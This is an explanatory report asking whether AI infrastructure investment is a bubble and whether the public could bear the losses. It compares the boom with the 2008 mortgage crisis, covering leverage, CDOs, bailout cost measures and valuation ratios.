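# Is AI investment a bubble, and could taxpayers bear the losses? The comparison with the 2000s mortgage crisis

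## What are bubbles, financial crises and bailouts, and who takes part in the AI boom?

The AI boom is the surge of investment in chips, data centres and AI companies that followed OpenAI's release of the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Just before the release, US spending on data centre construction was about $13 billion a year. By December 2025 the annual rate had passed $45 billion, according to *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, a report from the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly think tank that opposes any rescue of the industry. Construction is only part of the cost. Five companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) planned to spend $770 billion on data centres and related equipment in 2026, most of it for AI. Large technology companies paid for the early years of the boom mainly from profits, but since late 2025 the industry has borrowed heavily.

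Many people compare the AI boom with American housing in the 2000s, when a long rise in house prices ended in the government rescues of 2008. The comparison combines several events, any of which can happen without the next: prices fall, investors lose money, the economy shrinks, banks fail, and the government pays.

### Bubbles, market falls, recessions and financial crises

A bubble is a rise in asset prices well above what the assets' future earnings can justify, followed by a fall. Economists call the justified price the fundamental value. It is the sum of every payment the asset will make to its owner, with later payments counting for less, because money in hand today could earn interest in the meantime. If the asset pays d₁ after one year, d₂ after two and so on, and the interest rate is r, then

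V = d₁/(1 + r) + d₂/(1 + r)² + d₃/(1 + r)³ + …

A data centre that earns $10 million a year for ten years is worth about $67 million at an interest rate of 8%. If its equipment lasts only five years, it is worth about $40 million. An investor who paid $67 million because they wrongly expected the equipment to last ten years would have overpaid by about two thirds, even without any mania.

Economists disagree about how to use the word "bubble" because nobody can observe future earnings. Baumann and Janischewski (2025), in *What are Asset Price Bubbles?*, sorted 122 papers by their definitions. Most define a bubble as a gap between price and fundamental value, but some use only the price and define a bubble as any boom followed by a bust. The second definition is easier to apply, but only after the bust.

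A steep rise in share prices does not by itself prove that there is a bubble. *Why Bubbles Occur* (2025), published by the Chicago Federal Reserve, cites a count by Greenwood and colleagues (2019) of 40 episodes between 1928 and 2012 in which the shares of an American industry more than doubled within two years and also beat the wider market by a similar margin. In 21 of them, the shares fell by at least 40% within the next two years. In the other 19, they kept rising and returned 46% on average over the same period. Prices can also stay too high after traders notice, because a trader who thinks a share is overpriced may still buy it, expecting to sell to somebody more optimistic (the "greater fool").

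When share prices fall, shareholders become poorer, and the damage can stop there. A company does not owe its shareholders their money back, so a lower share price does not by itself push it into default. The fall can still hurt the wider economy, because people who feel poorer spend less. According to the Open Markets Institute, about 60% of Americans now own shares, compared with 10% at the time of the 1929 crash.

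A large enough drop in economic activity is a recession. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), the private body that dates American recessions, looks for a significant decline that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months. A short drop can still count if it is deep and widespread enough. The NBER's *Business Cycle Dating* lists the pandemic recession as lasting only from February to April 2020.

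A financial crisis, by contrast, is a breakdown in lending in which banks or similar institutions fail or come close to failing. In *Systemic Banking Crises Database*, Laeven and Valencia (2026) require both serious distress in the banking system, such as heavy losses or mass withdrawals, and large-scale government intervention. Intervention normally qualifies as large if the government takes at least three of six measures, which include freezing deposits, nationalising major banks and buying assets worth 5% of GDP or more. A stock market crash is not part of the test. They count 164 such crises since 1970, including borderline cases.

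### Why borrowed money changes the outcome

Leverage, the use of borrowed money to buy assets, often determines whether a fall in prices ruins an owner. Suppose two investors each buy a data centre for $100 million. Anna uses only her own money, while Ben puts in $10 million and borrows the other $90 million. The price of data centres then falls by 20%. Anna has lost a fifth of her money, but she still owns a building worth $80 million and can wait for prices to recover. Ben's building is also worth $80 million, but he owes $90 million. He has lost his entire $10 million, and if he has to sell, his lender gets back $10 million less than it lent. If prices had risen by 20% instead, Anna would have gained 20% and Ben 200% before interest, which is why people borrow.

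Lenders use leverage too. If Ben's lender raised the $90 million from $5 million of its own capital and $85 million of deposits, a loss of $10 million wipes out the capital and leaves the depositors $5 million short. This spread of losses from one institution to others, through debts, forced sales or fear, is called contagion.

A run happens when depositors or short-term lenders suspect trouble and rush to take their money out before others do. It can bring down a bank that would otherwise have survived. On 9 March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies and their investors, withdrew $42 billion in one day, nearly a quarter of its deposits. Over the next two days, Signature Bank lost more than $10 billion in deposits. The authorities then protected all deposits at both banks, including those above the normal insurance limit.

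Economists and campaigners still disagree about what that intervention achieved. Laeven and Valencia do not count the episode as a systemic crisis, partly because emergency lending peaked at about 1% of American bank liabilities, and they credit early action with stopping the runs from spreading. The Open Markets Institute argues that there was no real risk of contagion and that the guarantee was a favour to rich depositors. But it also says that the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank set off the run on another bank, First Republic, which is hard to reconcile with that view. Neither side can prove its case, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the guarantee.

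### Bailouts, open and hidden

A bailout is government help that spares a company's owners or creditors losses they would otherwise bear. In *Overt and Covert Bailouts*, the law professor Cheryl Block (1992) stressed that the help must be meant to keep a distressed enterprise from failing. A research tax credit that both healthy and failing firms can claim is an ordinary subsidy rather than a bailout.

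Overt bailouts are direct payments, loans, loan guarantees and, in the Open Markets Institute's version of Block's list, purchases of shares. In 1979 Congress authorised the government to guarantee up to $1.5 billion of loans to the carmaker Chrysler. Chrysler repaid its guaranteed debt early, and the Treasury made $311 million by selling the rights it had received in the deal to buy Chrysler shares. Block still calls this a bailout, with good reason, because the government took on a risk that commercial lenders had refused.

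Covert bailouts work through relief from taxes or legal duties, or through protection from competitors. Congress gave the struggling steel industry exemptions from clean-air rules in 1981. Two years later the Reagan administration raised tariffs on imported motorcycles with engines above 700 cubic centimetres. The order did not name Harley-Davidson, but it was the only American company making such engines. The "failing firm" defence in competition law is a permanent form of covert bailout. Under it, regulators may let a company buy a rival that is about to fail, even if they would otherwise block the purchase.

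This kind of help is hard to count because much of it never appears as spending, and it is also hard to abolish. Congress promised to end bailouts after the 2008 crisis, but in *Measuring the True Cost of Government Bailout*, Block expected indirect forms to continue even if the overt ones stopped. Her examples include new tax credits, generous interpretations of the tax rules and help from the Federal Reserve outside the normal budget, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Businesses still benefitting from hidden federal bailouts*.

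Governments can also commit public money before anything goes wrong. A backstop is a promise to pay if a private borrower cannot. It creates a contingent liability, a payment owed only if some event happens. In 1957, for instance, the American government agreed by law to cover up to $500 million of damages from a nuclear accident, on top of $60 million of private insurance, because power companies would not build reactors without that protection. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested a federal backstop for AI infrastructure in November 2025 and withdrew the remark after a public outcry.

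Such promises have a downside even when nobody calls on them, because they create moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when somebody else will bear part of the loss. Block saw it in the American savings and loan associations of the 1980s. These mortgage lenders arguably knew a crisis was coming and kept gambling because they expected the government to step in.

The usual alternative to a bailout is bankruptcy, which does not always close the company. Under Chapter 11 of the American bankruptcy code, a company can keep operating while its creditors negotiate how much each will give up. The losses fall on people who chose to invest in the company or do business with it. If a data centre's owner went bankrupt, the centre could keep running while ownership passed to the creditors.

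### Who can end up paying

"The public" covers four groups, and each bears losses in a different way. Taxpayers lose when the government spends, lends or guarantees money that it does not get back, or gives up tax it would have collected. Taxpayers do not pay for every bailout. The federal agency that insures bank deposits covered an estimated $20 billion of Silicon Valley Bank's losses from a fund that banks pay into, and Laeven and Valencia record no fiscal cost from restructuring the failed banks.

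Ratepayers are the customers of a regulated electricity company, and their bills cover the cost of its plants and lines. If the company builds a power station for a data centre that closes early, the remaining customers may have to pay for the station. This can happen without a government or central bank deciding to bail anyone out. Whether customers pay depends on the company's contract with the data centre and on the regulator who approves the bills.

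Savers hold shares, bonds and loans, often through a pension fund and without knowing it. Some of their money goes into private credit, which consists of loans that are made by investment funds instead of banks and are not traded on public markets. In August 2025 President Trump ordered regulators to make it easier for workers' retirement accounts, which hold about $12.5 trillion, to invest in private markets like this one. If a saver's fund lends to an AI company that defaults, the saver loses money, as any investor might.

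Policyholders have bought life insurance or an annuity, a contract that pays a regular income in retirement. Insurers invest the premiums and are among the main suppliers of money to private credit. Because an insurer typically owes a policyholder a promised sum, its shareholders take the first losses, and policyholders are at risk only if the insurer cannot pay. Many households belong to all four groups.

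### Who pays whom in the AI boom

Most of the companies in the boom are one another's customers. The table follows the chain from the chips to the lenders.

| Participant | What it sells | Who pays it | Whom it pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker, such as Nvidia | The specialised chips that train and run AI models | Hyperscalers and neoclouds | Manufacturers such as Taiwan's TSMC |
| Hyperscaler: one of the largest cloud computing companies, such as Amazon or Microsoft | Computing power, alongside older products such as software and advertising | AI developers, other businesses and advertisers | Chip makers, data centre developers, electricity companies, lenders |
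| Neocloud: a smaller company, such as CoreWeave, that rents out AI chips | Computing power | AI developers and hyperscalers | Chip makers, data centre developers, lenders |
| Data centre developer | Buildings with power and cooling | Hyperscalers and neoclouds, as rent | Builders, electricity companies, lenders |
| AI developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic | Access to AI models | Subscribers and businesses | Hyperscalers and neoclouds |
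| Lender: a bank, bond investor or private credit fund | Loans | Borrowers all along the chain | Its own depositors, savers or policyholders |

A chip maker gets its money when it delivers the chips, but the hyperscaler or neocloud that bought them earns the cost back over several years from AI developers, who in turn depend on people and businesses paying to use their models. In 2025 about 70% of OpenAI's revenue came from ChatGPT subscriptions, and only about 5% of the chatbot's users paid for one, according to reporting that the Open Markets Institute cites. If these customers spend less than the industry expects, developers have less to spend on computing, and hyperscalers and neoclouds have less to spend on chips. The shortfall does most harm to companies that have debts to service and no other business. A neocloud that borrowed to buy its chips is therefore closer to Ben's position,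 while a hyperscaler with large profits from advertising or software is closer to Anna's.

A company can fit more than one row of the table. Alphabet and Meta, for example, build both their own AI models and their own data centres. Some suppliers also invest in, lend to or guarantee the customers who buy their products, an arrangement known as circular financing. This lets a customer buy more than it could otherwise afford, but if the customer fails, the supplier loses both future sales and the money it put in.

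### Two separate claims

Warnings about an AI bubble often claim both that AI investment will lose money and that the public will bear the loss. Whether the investment loses money depends on what AI companies will earn compared with what investors have paid. Who bears any loss depends on who holds the debts, the terms of the contracts and what governments choose to do. The Open Markets Institute expects a crash but treats public losses as a choice, arguing that technology companies are not like banks and that the government could let them fail.

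A company's financial trouble does not always leave taxpayers with losses. When the securities firm Drexel Burnham Lambert collapsed in 1990, the government refused to help, and the losses stayed private. In the Chrysler rescue, taxpayers took on the risk but made a profit. Households could also face costs even if the AI boom succeeds, because their electricity bills may include the cost of power lines built for profitable data centres.

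## What happened in the mortgage crisis, and what did the rescues cost the public?

In the American mortgage crisis, investors lost money and the public took on a large part of the risk. When house prices fell, many borrowers stopped paying their mortgages. The fall in prices did so much damage because of how banks had packaged the mortgages, and because many firms holding the packages had bought them with very short-term loans. Between March and October 2008, the authorities rescued an investment bank, two mortgage companies, an insurer and most of the country's largest banks.

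### How mortgages became "safe" securities

A lender that keeps a mortgage loses money if the borrower defaults, so it has a reason to check whether the borrower can pay. During the 2000s many lenders sold their loans soon after making them, so they had less reason to check. In 2006 Washington Mutual, a large savings bank, made more than $42.6 billion of "option ARM" mortgages, which let borrowers pay so little each month that the debt could grow. According to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, a report by a US Senate subcommittee, the bank also approved high-risk borrowers for larger loans than they could afford. It sold many of its loans to investors, including Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-chartered companies that bought and guaranteed mortgages.

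Securitisation means pooling loans and selling claims on the payments to investors. A bank would pool thousands of mortgages and divide the claims into tranches, slices ranked by who gets paid first. The bottom tranche takes the first losses. Rating agencies, which grade debt by its risk of default, gave the top tranches their best grade, triple-A. Tranches near the bottom got lower grades such as BBB and were harder to sell.

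To create a buyer for the BBB tranches, the banks set up collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which bought these tranches from many different pools and raised the money by selling tranches of their own. The agencies rated most of the new tranches triple-A, even though the assets underneath were mainly low-rated. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *The CDO Machine*, a chapter in the official inquiry's report, banks and agencies both reasoned that if one security went bad, another was very unlikely to go bad at the same time. They expected good loans in one region to make up for bad loans in another.

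CDOs then began to buy tranches of other CDOs. At least half of the lower-rated tranches of Kleros III, a CDO put together by the Swiss bank UBS, went into other CDOs. Managers earned fees on the amount they managed, and they outbid earlier investors such as insurance companies. Specialist bond insurers had once analysed those investors' deals. Mortgage CDO sales more than doubled from 2005 to 2006, to $226 billion, even as other investors withdrew, according to an account in Fortune (2010).

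The insurer AIG made the tranches look even safer by selling credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a borrower or security defaults. In exchange for regular premiums, AIG promised to cover any losses on CDO tranches. Some of the banks that arranged CDOs also kept the top tranches and set aside little or no capital against losses. Much of the risk ended up with a few large firms that trusted the same models, although selling the loans on should have spread it among many investors. The commission found that the greatest losses fell on CDO arrangers such as Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and UBS, and on guarantors such as AIG.

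### How a modest rise in defaults could wipe out a triple-A tranche

Suppose 100 pools each hold $100 million of mortgages. In every pool, the lowest tranche absorbs the first $5 million of losses, a BBB tranche absorbs the next $5 million, and investors in higher tranches own the other $90 million. When a borrower defaults, the pool recovers half of the loan by selling the house. So 10% of the loans can default before the BBB tranche loses anything, and it loses everything if 20% default.

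A bank now builds a CDO from the 100 BBB tranches, which together are worth $500 million. The CDO's junior tranche absorbs the first $100 million of losses. The remaining $400 million gets a triple-A rating.

To see where the rating comes from, suppose that each BBB tranche has a 1 in 20 chance of becoming worthless and otherwise pays in full. The triple-A tranche then loses money only if more than 20 of the 100 fail. If the failures are independent of one another, like separate rolls of a die, the probability is

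P = Σ C(100, k) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 21 to k = 100

which comes to about 1 in 50 million. If house prices fall everywhere and all the pools fail together, the probability is 1 in 20. The individual mortgages are equally risky in both cases, so the triple-A rating rests almost entirely on the assumption of independence.

The next table shows what happens when defaults rise by the same amount in all 100 pools.

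| Loans that default | Loss on each pool | Loss on each BBB tranche | Loss on the CDO's triple-A tranche |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| 12% | 6% | 20% | 0% |
| 16% | 8% | 60% | 50% |
| 20% | 10% | 100% | 100% |

If defaults rise from 12% to 20%, the CDO's triple-A tranche goes from no loss to total loss, while the owners of the top $90 million of each original pool still lose nothing. The CDO does much worse because it holds the same thin slice of every pool, and losses that reach that slice soon wipe it out.

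Real pools were more complicated than this, but the independence assumption failed in much the same way. Borrowers across the country defaulted in large numbers wherever lenders had made the most high-risk loans. The commission concluded that the securities were highly correlated.

### Why the losses turned into runs

Investment banks had borrowed much of their money overnight, so they could not wait to see how much a bad security would eventually pay, as an investor who owned it outright could. They borrowed through repurchase agreements, or repos, in which a bank sells a bond for cash and agrees to buy it back shortly afterwards, often the next day, at a slightly higher price. The lender pays a little less than the bond is worth. This gap, called the haircut, protects the lender if the bank fails to buy the bond back.

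Suppose a bank funds $60 billion of mortgage bonds in this way with a haircut of 5%. If nervous lenders raise the haircut to 20%, the bank has to find another $9 billion in cash almost at once. If the lenders refuse to lend at all, it has to find $57 billion. It can sell the bonds, but other banks in the same trouble are selling similar ones, and each sale pushes the price down further.

Bear Stearns, the fifth-largest American securities firm, had little capital to absorb such a shock. At the end of 2007 it had $11.8 billion of its own capital and $383.6 billion of liabilities, and it relied on between $50 billion and $70 billion in overnight loans, according to commission figures in Slate's *Hock Around the Clock*. A 3% fall in the value of its assets would have wiped out its capital. Ben, the data centre investor who borrowed 90% of the price, could have survived a fall three times as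 large.

Even without proof that such a firm was insolvent, lenders had reason to withdraw their money. An overnight loan earns very little interest, so even a small chance of not being repaid was enough, and the last to withdraw stood to lose the most. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission described how doubts about the assets of Lehman Brothers, the fourth-largest securities firm, could be self-fulfilling. Lenders who thought the assets were worth less than Lehman said would withdraw their money or demand more collateral. Lehman would then have to sell assets at fire-sale prices, and the losses could use up its capital almost overnight.

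AIG faced a similar drain of cash, although it was an insurer. According to the GAO, Congress's audit office, AIG's swap contracts required it to hand over more collateral whenever the CDOs lost value or its own condition worsened. AIG therefore needed large sums of cash before the final losses on the CDOs were known. It also lent out securities for cash and invested some of it in mortgage securities. When those fell in value too, the firms that had borrowed AIG's securities wanted their cash back.

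### The rescues of 2008, and who gained from them

On 10 March 2008 the rating agency Moody's downgraded more than 160 tranches of mortgage securities that Bear Stearns had put together. Clients and lenders pulled out, and within four days Bear had used up nearly all its liquid assets. The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, lent it $30 billion through JPMorgan Chase, a larger bank that agreed over the following weekend to buy Bear. To make the deal possible, the Fed lent another $29 billion to a new company that took over a portfolio of Bear's mortgage assets. JPMorgan agreed to take the first $1 billion of losses on the portfolio, and the Fed stood to lose up to $29 billion after that. Bear's shareholders got $10 a share, about a third of the price just before the rescue, while its creditors escaped losses.

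Fed chairman Ben Bernanke told Congress that the danger went well beyond one company. Bear had 750,000 derivatives contracts and traded with about 5,000 other firms, according to *Governmental Rescues of "Too-Big-to-Fail" Financial Institutions*, a 2010 staff report from the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. On the weekend of the sale, the Fed also began offering overnight loans to the remaining large securities firms, which had never been able to borrow from it directly this way.

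IndyMac, a Californian bank and mortgage lender, failed next, in July, after depositors had queued to withdraw their savings. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) protected deposits up to the limit, then normally $100,000. Customers with more than that initially got back half of the excess. The failure cost the FDIC's insurance fund, which banks pay into, more than $10 billion.

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were a far larger problem. At the end of 2007 they owned or guaranteed $5.3 trillion of mortgage assets and had only $70.7 billion of capital. The government took control of both on 6 September 2008, and the Treasury promised to buy up to $100 billion of preferred shares in each, a limit it later raised and then temporarily removed. Preferred shares pay a dividend, and their holders are paid before ordinary shareholders but after lenders. The rescue nearly wiped out the ordinary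 shareholders but spared the companies' debt holders, who included foreign governments.

Lehman was the exception to the rescues. Officials spent the weekend of 12–14 September looking for a buyer, found none, and let the firm file for bankruptcy on 15 September. Most of the damage came through its short-term debt. The Reserve Primary Fund, a money market fund that promised savers they could always withdraw every dollar they put in, held almost $800 million of Lehman's debt and could not keep its promise. Investors pulled money out of many similar funds until the Treasury guaranteed them on 19 September. Fed lending to securities firms through the facility it had opened in March rose from zero in the week before the bankruptcy to $59.7 billion two days after it. Some economists argue that the government should have rescued Lehman too.

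Within days the authorities reversed course, and the Fed lent AIG $85 billion after officials had at first resisted a rescue. According to The New York Times' *The Reckoning* (2008), AIG's largest trading partner was the investment bank Goldman Sachs, and people close to AIG said AIG's collapse could have left Goldman as much as $20 billion short. The Fed later financed a company that bought CDOs from AIG's trading partners, who agreed in return to cancel their swaps. These measures therefore also rescued the banks that had bought protection from AIG.

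Washington Mutual failed on 25 September. The FDIC seized the bank and sold it to JPMorgan for $1.9 billion. The sale protected all depositors and cost the insurance fund nothing, but shareholders and many bondholders took heavy losses. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission staff counted Lehman and Washington Mutual as the two large financial institutions that regulators allowed to fail. Both failures disrupted markets, and officials then seemed determined not to allow another.

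In October Congress created the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP) and gave the Treasury up to $700 billion to buy or insure troubled assets. The Treasury used most of the money it spent to buy preferred shares in financial firms, both healthy and weak. The banks JPMorgan and Wells Fargo received $25 billion each. The programme later funded help for car makers and homeowners. The FDIC raised its insurance limit to $250,000 and began to guarantee new bank debt.

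### Three ways to measure the cost

The total committed, which covers everything the government might have spent, lent or guaranteed, is the largest measure of the rescues and the easiest to find. A 2015 Forbes article put this total at $16.8 trillion. It shows how much the government was prepared to risk, but it overstates the cost because it includes loans that borrowers repaid in full.

Another method is to compare what the government paid out with what it got back once the rescue is over. By this measure, TARP made a fairly small loss. In its final report on the programme, the Congressional Budget Office (2024) found that the Treasury had paid out $444 billion at a net cost of $31 billion. The government gained $9 billion on its support for banks and other financial firms, even after losing $15 billion on AIG. It lost $12 billion on the car makers and spent $31 billion on programmes to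 prevent foreclosures, mostly as grants.

The third measure is the value of the risk when the government took it on, calculated as the gap between what the government put in and what a private investor would have paid for the same claims that day. The economist Deborah Lucas used this method in *Measuring the Cost of Bailouts* (2019) and estimated the total direct cost of the American rescues at about $500 billion, or 3.5% of GDP in 2009.

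The three measures give very different answers for the same rescue.

| Rescue | Sum committed | Result after repayments | Value of the risk at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | $445 billion | Gain of $58 billion by 2014 | Cost of $311 billion |
| TARP | $700 billion | Cost of $31 billion | Cost of $90 billion |
| Wider deposit insurance | $500 billion credit line for the FDIC | FDIC borrowed nothing from the Treasury | Cost of $10 billion |

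The figures in the last column are Lucas's. The rest of her total is $60 billion for the Federal Housing Administration, a government agency that insures mortgages, $21 billion for the Fed's emergency lending and $6 billion for a fund that supported small banks. Almost three quarters of the total came from mortgage guarantees rather than from the better-known rescues of Wall Street firms. The Fed put far more than $21 billion at risk, but it usually lent for short periods and against ample collateral.

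Deposit insurance worked differently because the law makes surviving banks refill the fund. The fund held about $52 billion in mid-2008 and was $20.9 billion in deficit at its lowest point, around the start of 2010. Bank fees raised it to $25 billion by the end of 2012, so stronger banks in effect paid much of the bill for weaker ones. Taxpayers would have lost money only if so many banks had been in trouble that the rest could not refill the fund.

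### Did taxpayers make a profit?

President Obama said in 2012, "We got back every dime used to rescue the banks." That is right in cash terms, and TARP's support for financial firms other than AIG made a profit of about $24 billion. But TARP as a whole, which his statement did not cover, lost money.

The larger claim of a profit depends on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. In *The financial crisis bailouts* (2019), a companion paper, Lucas added up the payments in the two companies' annual reports. By 2014 the Treasury had paid in $187 billion and collected $245 billion, a gain of $58 billion. In the early years the companies often could not afford the 10% dividend they owed the Treasury, so they drew more money from the Treasury to pay it. This raised both totals by the same amount and did not change the gain. Most of the gain came after 2012, when the Treasury replaced the fixed dividend with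 a claim on all the companies' profits.

A cash gain of this kind can hide a real cost. Suppose the Treasury pays $100 for shares in a failing bank. There is an 80% chance that the bank recovers and pays back $110, and a 20% chance that it pays back only $20, so the average repayment is $92. A private investor would offer less than that, perhaps $85, because the bad outcome would probably come during a slump, when losses hurt most. The Treasury has therefore given away $15 of value on the day of the deal, even though there is an 80% chance that its accounts will later show a $10 profit.

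In 2008, a large loss to the public was a serious possibility. The Congressional Budget Office at one point expected TARP to cost $356 billion, and in early 2010 it still expected a loss of $109 billion, according to HousingWire. Some of the shares the Treasury bought were much riskier than others. Updating her work in *How Much Do Guarantees and Bailouts Cost the Government?* (2024), Lucas listed a subsidy of $25.2 billion in a $40 billion investment in AIG, but only $1.75 billion in the $25 billion invested in Wells Fargo.

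Parts of Lucas's estimate are rough. For deposit insurance, she assumed a 10% chance that the FDIC would draw its whole $500 billion credit line and fail to repay a fifth of it, an assumption she called "admittedly arbitrary". Her figure for TARP includes $100 billion of spending that had not yet happened, for which she assumed the average subsidy rate on earlier deals. Including the housing agency is also debatable, because it is part of the government, which cannot easily bail itself out. Counting only help that mainly benefited private investors lowers the total to about $418 billion.

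A deeper disagreement is over how to price risk. Federal budget rules value most government loans using the Treasury's low borrowing rate, with no extra charge for the chance that losses arrive in a recession. Lucas argues that taxpayers bear that risk whether or not the budget shows it, because they must cover any loss through higher taxes or lower spending. Anyone who thinks the government can bear risk at a lower cost than private investors would estimate a smaller cost than hers. But calling the rescues profitable based on cash alone means treating the government's risk as free, when private investors were unwilling to take that risk on the same terms.

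Creditors gained the most on the day of a rescue. Before the crisis, Fannie Mae's ten-year borrowing rate was less than 0.1 percentage points above the Treasury's. Just before the rescue, the gap had widened to 2 points, so the company's existing debt had lost value. The government's support restored much of that value. Shareholders had gained earlier, in the years when the expectation of a rescue let the company borrow cheaply.

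All three measures leave out the jobs, savings and homes that millions of Americans lost, the tax revenue lost in the recession, and any further damage the rescues prevented. A study by the economists Pietro Veronesi and Luigi Zingales compared benefits with costs, but only for the aid to the largest banks. It estimated that the aid raised the value of the banks' shares and debt by $131 billion and cost taxpayers between $25 billion and $47 billion.

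## Are AI companies priced as a bubble?

The mortgage crisis began when assets turned out to be worth less than their buyers had paid. Whether that is true of AI depends on future profits, and the available tests give conflicting results. American shares look very expensive compared with the profits of the past ten years, but fairly ordinary compared with the profits analysts expect next year. AI companies also need far more revenue than they had in 2025 to earn back what the industry is spending on chips and buildings. Share prices fell steeply in South Korea, China and the United States during 2026, but that alone does not show that the earlier prices were unreasonable.

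### A useful technology can still be a bad investment

By late 2026 there is little doubt that AI works. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026), a review of the evidence up to May 2026, cites experiments in which AI helped professional writers work faster and customer-support staff handle more requests. But investors also need the companies they own to keep enough of the benefit as profit.

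Competition can pass most of the benefit of AI to customers. If several developers sell similar models, each has to cut its prices towards the cost of running them. Wang and Chen warn that the developers' share prices may then be too high even if AI makes the whole economy more productive.

The value of AI companies also depends on when their profits arrive. At an interest rate of 8%, $100 of profit in ten years is worth only $46 today. Businesses often need years to reorganise around a new technology, and in a February 2026 NBER study, about 90% of firms said AI had not yet affected their productivity.

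The internet is the best-known example of a technology that succeeded while many of its early investors lost money. A technology-heavy Nasdaq share index rose by nearly 1,100% between 1995 and March 2000, then fell by more than 80% over the next two and a half years, according to The Economist's article *How to spot a bubble bursting*.

### Share prices compared with profits

The price-earnings ratio is a company's share price divided by its yearly profit per share. Analysts also calculate it for an index such as the S&P 500, which covers about 500 large American companies. The forward ratio uses the profits that analysts expect over the next twelve months. The cyclically adjusted ratio, or CAPE, uses average inflation-adjusted profits over the past ten years, so that one unusually good year cannot make shares look cheap.

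The table compares figures from early November 2026 with those from around the dot-com peak. The figures for 2000 are approximate, except for the CAPE, which dates from December 1999.

| Measure for the S&P 500 | 2026 | Around 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Forward price-earnings ratio | 17.7 | About 25 |
| CAPE | 38.9 | 44.2 |
| Expected profits as a percentage of price, minus the ten-year Treasury yield | 0.8 points | About −2 points |
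| Share of the index in its five largest companies | About 30% (late 2025) | Under 20% |

The forward ratio is the best evidence against a bubble, because prices in a classic bubble rise faster than profits. The ratio was below its ten-year average of 19.1 and at its lowest since November 2023, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Forward P/E Falls to 17.7* (2026). It fell because profit forecasts rose faster than prices. Between the start of 2026 and 21 October, expected profits grew by 31% and the S&P 500 by 13.3%, according to Yardeni Research figures in EconoTimes' *S&P 500 Profit Forecasts Climb 31% as Valuation Multiple Falls* (2026).

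The CAPE, by contrast, was 38.9, more than double its long-run average of 17.45, according to The Culled Criterion's *Is the S&P 500 Cheap Now?* (2026). The measure can make companies whose profits have grown quickly look more expensive than they are, because its ten-year average of profits includes years when the companies were much smaller. It is also a poor guide to timing. Leger's *Shiller CAPE Ratio* (2026) treats a high CAPE as a sign of lower long-term returns, but not of an imminent crash.

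Which ratio is more reliable depends largely on whether the current boom in profits lasts, and AI spending itself produces some of those profits. Suppose a chip maker sells chips for $100 that cost it $30 to make. It immediately reports a $70 profit. The cloud company that bought the chips spreads the cost over five years, so it reports an expense of only $20 in the first year. The two companies' combined profits rise by $50 in that year, even if nobody has yet paid to use the chips. In each of the next four years, the same purchase lowers their combined profits by $20. While spending keeps growing, profits from new sales exceed the expenses from earlier purchases. If spending levels off or falls, those expenses weigh more heavily on profits, and the forward ratio turns out to have been too optimistic.

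The equity premium is the extra return that investors expect for holding shares instead of safe government bonds. A rough estimate is the earnings yield, which is expected profits divided by the share price, minus the yield on Treasury bonds. Analysts expected the S&P 500 companies to earn $427.70 per index unit in 2027, according to MarketWatch's *Analysts see record S&P 500 earnings next year* (2026). The index closed at 7,301.65 on 4 December, so the earnings yield was about 5.9%. The ten-year Treasury yield was 5.01% that day, so the estimated premium was less than one percentage point.

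That is a small reward for the risk of holding shares. If profits were 15% below forecast, the gap would disappear, and MarketWatch notes that analysts tend to overestimate profits a year ahead. The comparison somewhat understates the value of shares, because company profits usually rise with inflation while the payments on an ordinary Treasury bond stay fixed. Shares were also better value against bonds than in 2000, when the earnings yield was well below the Treasury yield.

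In late 2025 the five largest companies in the S&P 500 (Nvidia, Microsoft, Apple, Alphabet and Amazon) made up about 30% of the index, the highest share in half a century. This concentration would spread the damage if their prices were too high, though it does not show that they were. If all five fell by 30% and other stocks held steady, the index would fall by about 9%, reducing the savings of people who hold index funds but never chose to invest in AI.

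### How much revenue one year's spending needs

Ratios for the whole index include grocers and banks. A more direct test is to ask how much customers would have to pay for the AI industry to earn a reasonable return on its spending. Wang and Chen cite an estimate from the bank Goldman Sachs that AI-related investment will reach about $765 billion in 2026. If investors want a yearly return of r, the equipment lasts L years, and a share m of revenue is left after running costs such as electricity and staff, then the revenue needed each year is

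R = (765 billion ÷ m) × r / (1 − (1 + r)⁻ᴸ)

If investors are to recover their $765 billion with a 10% return over a five-year life, they must receive about $202 billion a year. At a 60% margin, 40 cents of each dollar of revenue goes on running costs, so customers would have to pay about $336 billion a year.

The answer changes a great deal with the life of the equipment and the margin.

| Life of the equipment | Revenue needed each year at a 60% margin | Revenue needed each year at a 40% margin |
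|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $513 billion | $769 billion |
| 5 years | $336 billion | $505 billion |
| 8 years | $239 billion | $358 billion |

Buildings last longer than chips, so if 40% of the money went on buildings and power equipment that last 20 years, the main estimate would fall from $336 billion to about $262 billion. Wang and Chen propose a stricter version, in which the owner must earn the full return on the original sum every year, even after recovering part of it. That raises the requirement to about $383 billion.

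All these figures cover only 2026 spending. If the industry spent $765 billion every year on equipment that lasted five years, five years' worth of it would be running at once, and customers would have to pay about $1.7 trillion a year. In Goldman's model, spending rises to about $1.6 trillion in 2031.

OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was about $13 billion, or 4% of the $336 billion. The industry's gap is smaller than this suggests, because OpenAI is only one seller and revenue has been growing quickly. Microsoft, Amazon and Google also sell AI through their cloud services, and Meta uses it to sell more advertising, so some of the return never appears as AI revenue. But adding up every company's AI sales would exaggerate the total. If a customer pays OpenAI $10 and OpenAI pays a cloud company $8 for computing power, their sales add up to $18, but only $10 has come in from outside the industry.

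Nvidia's sales cannot fill the gap either. The company reported revenue of $81.6 billion for the first quarter of its 2027 financial year, $75.2 billion of it from data centres. This revenue supports Nvidia's share price, but for Nvidia's customers it is part of the cost they still have to earn back.

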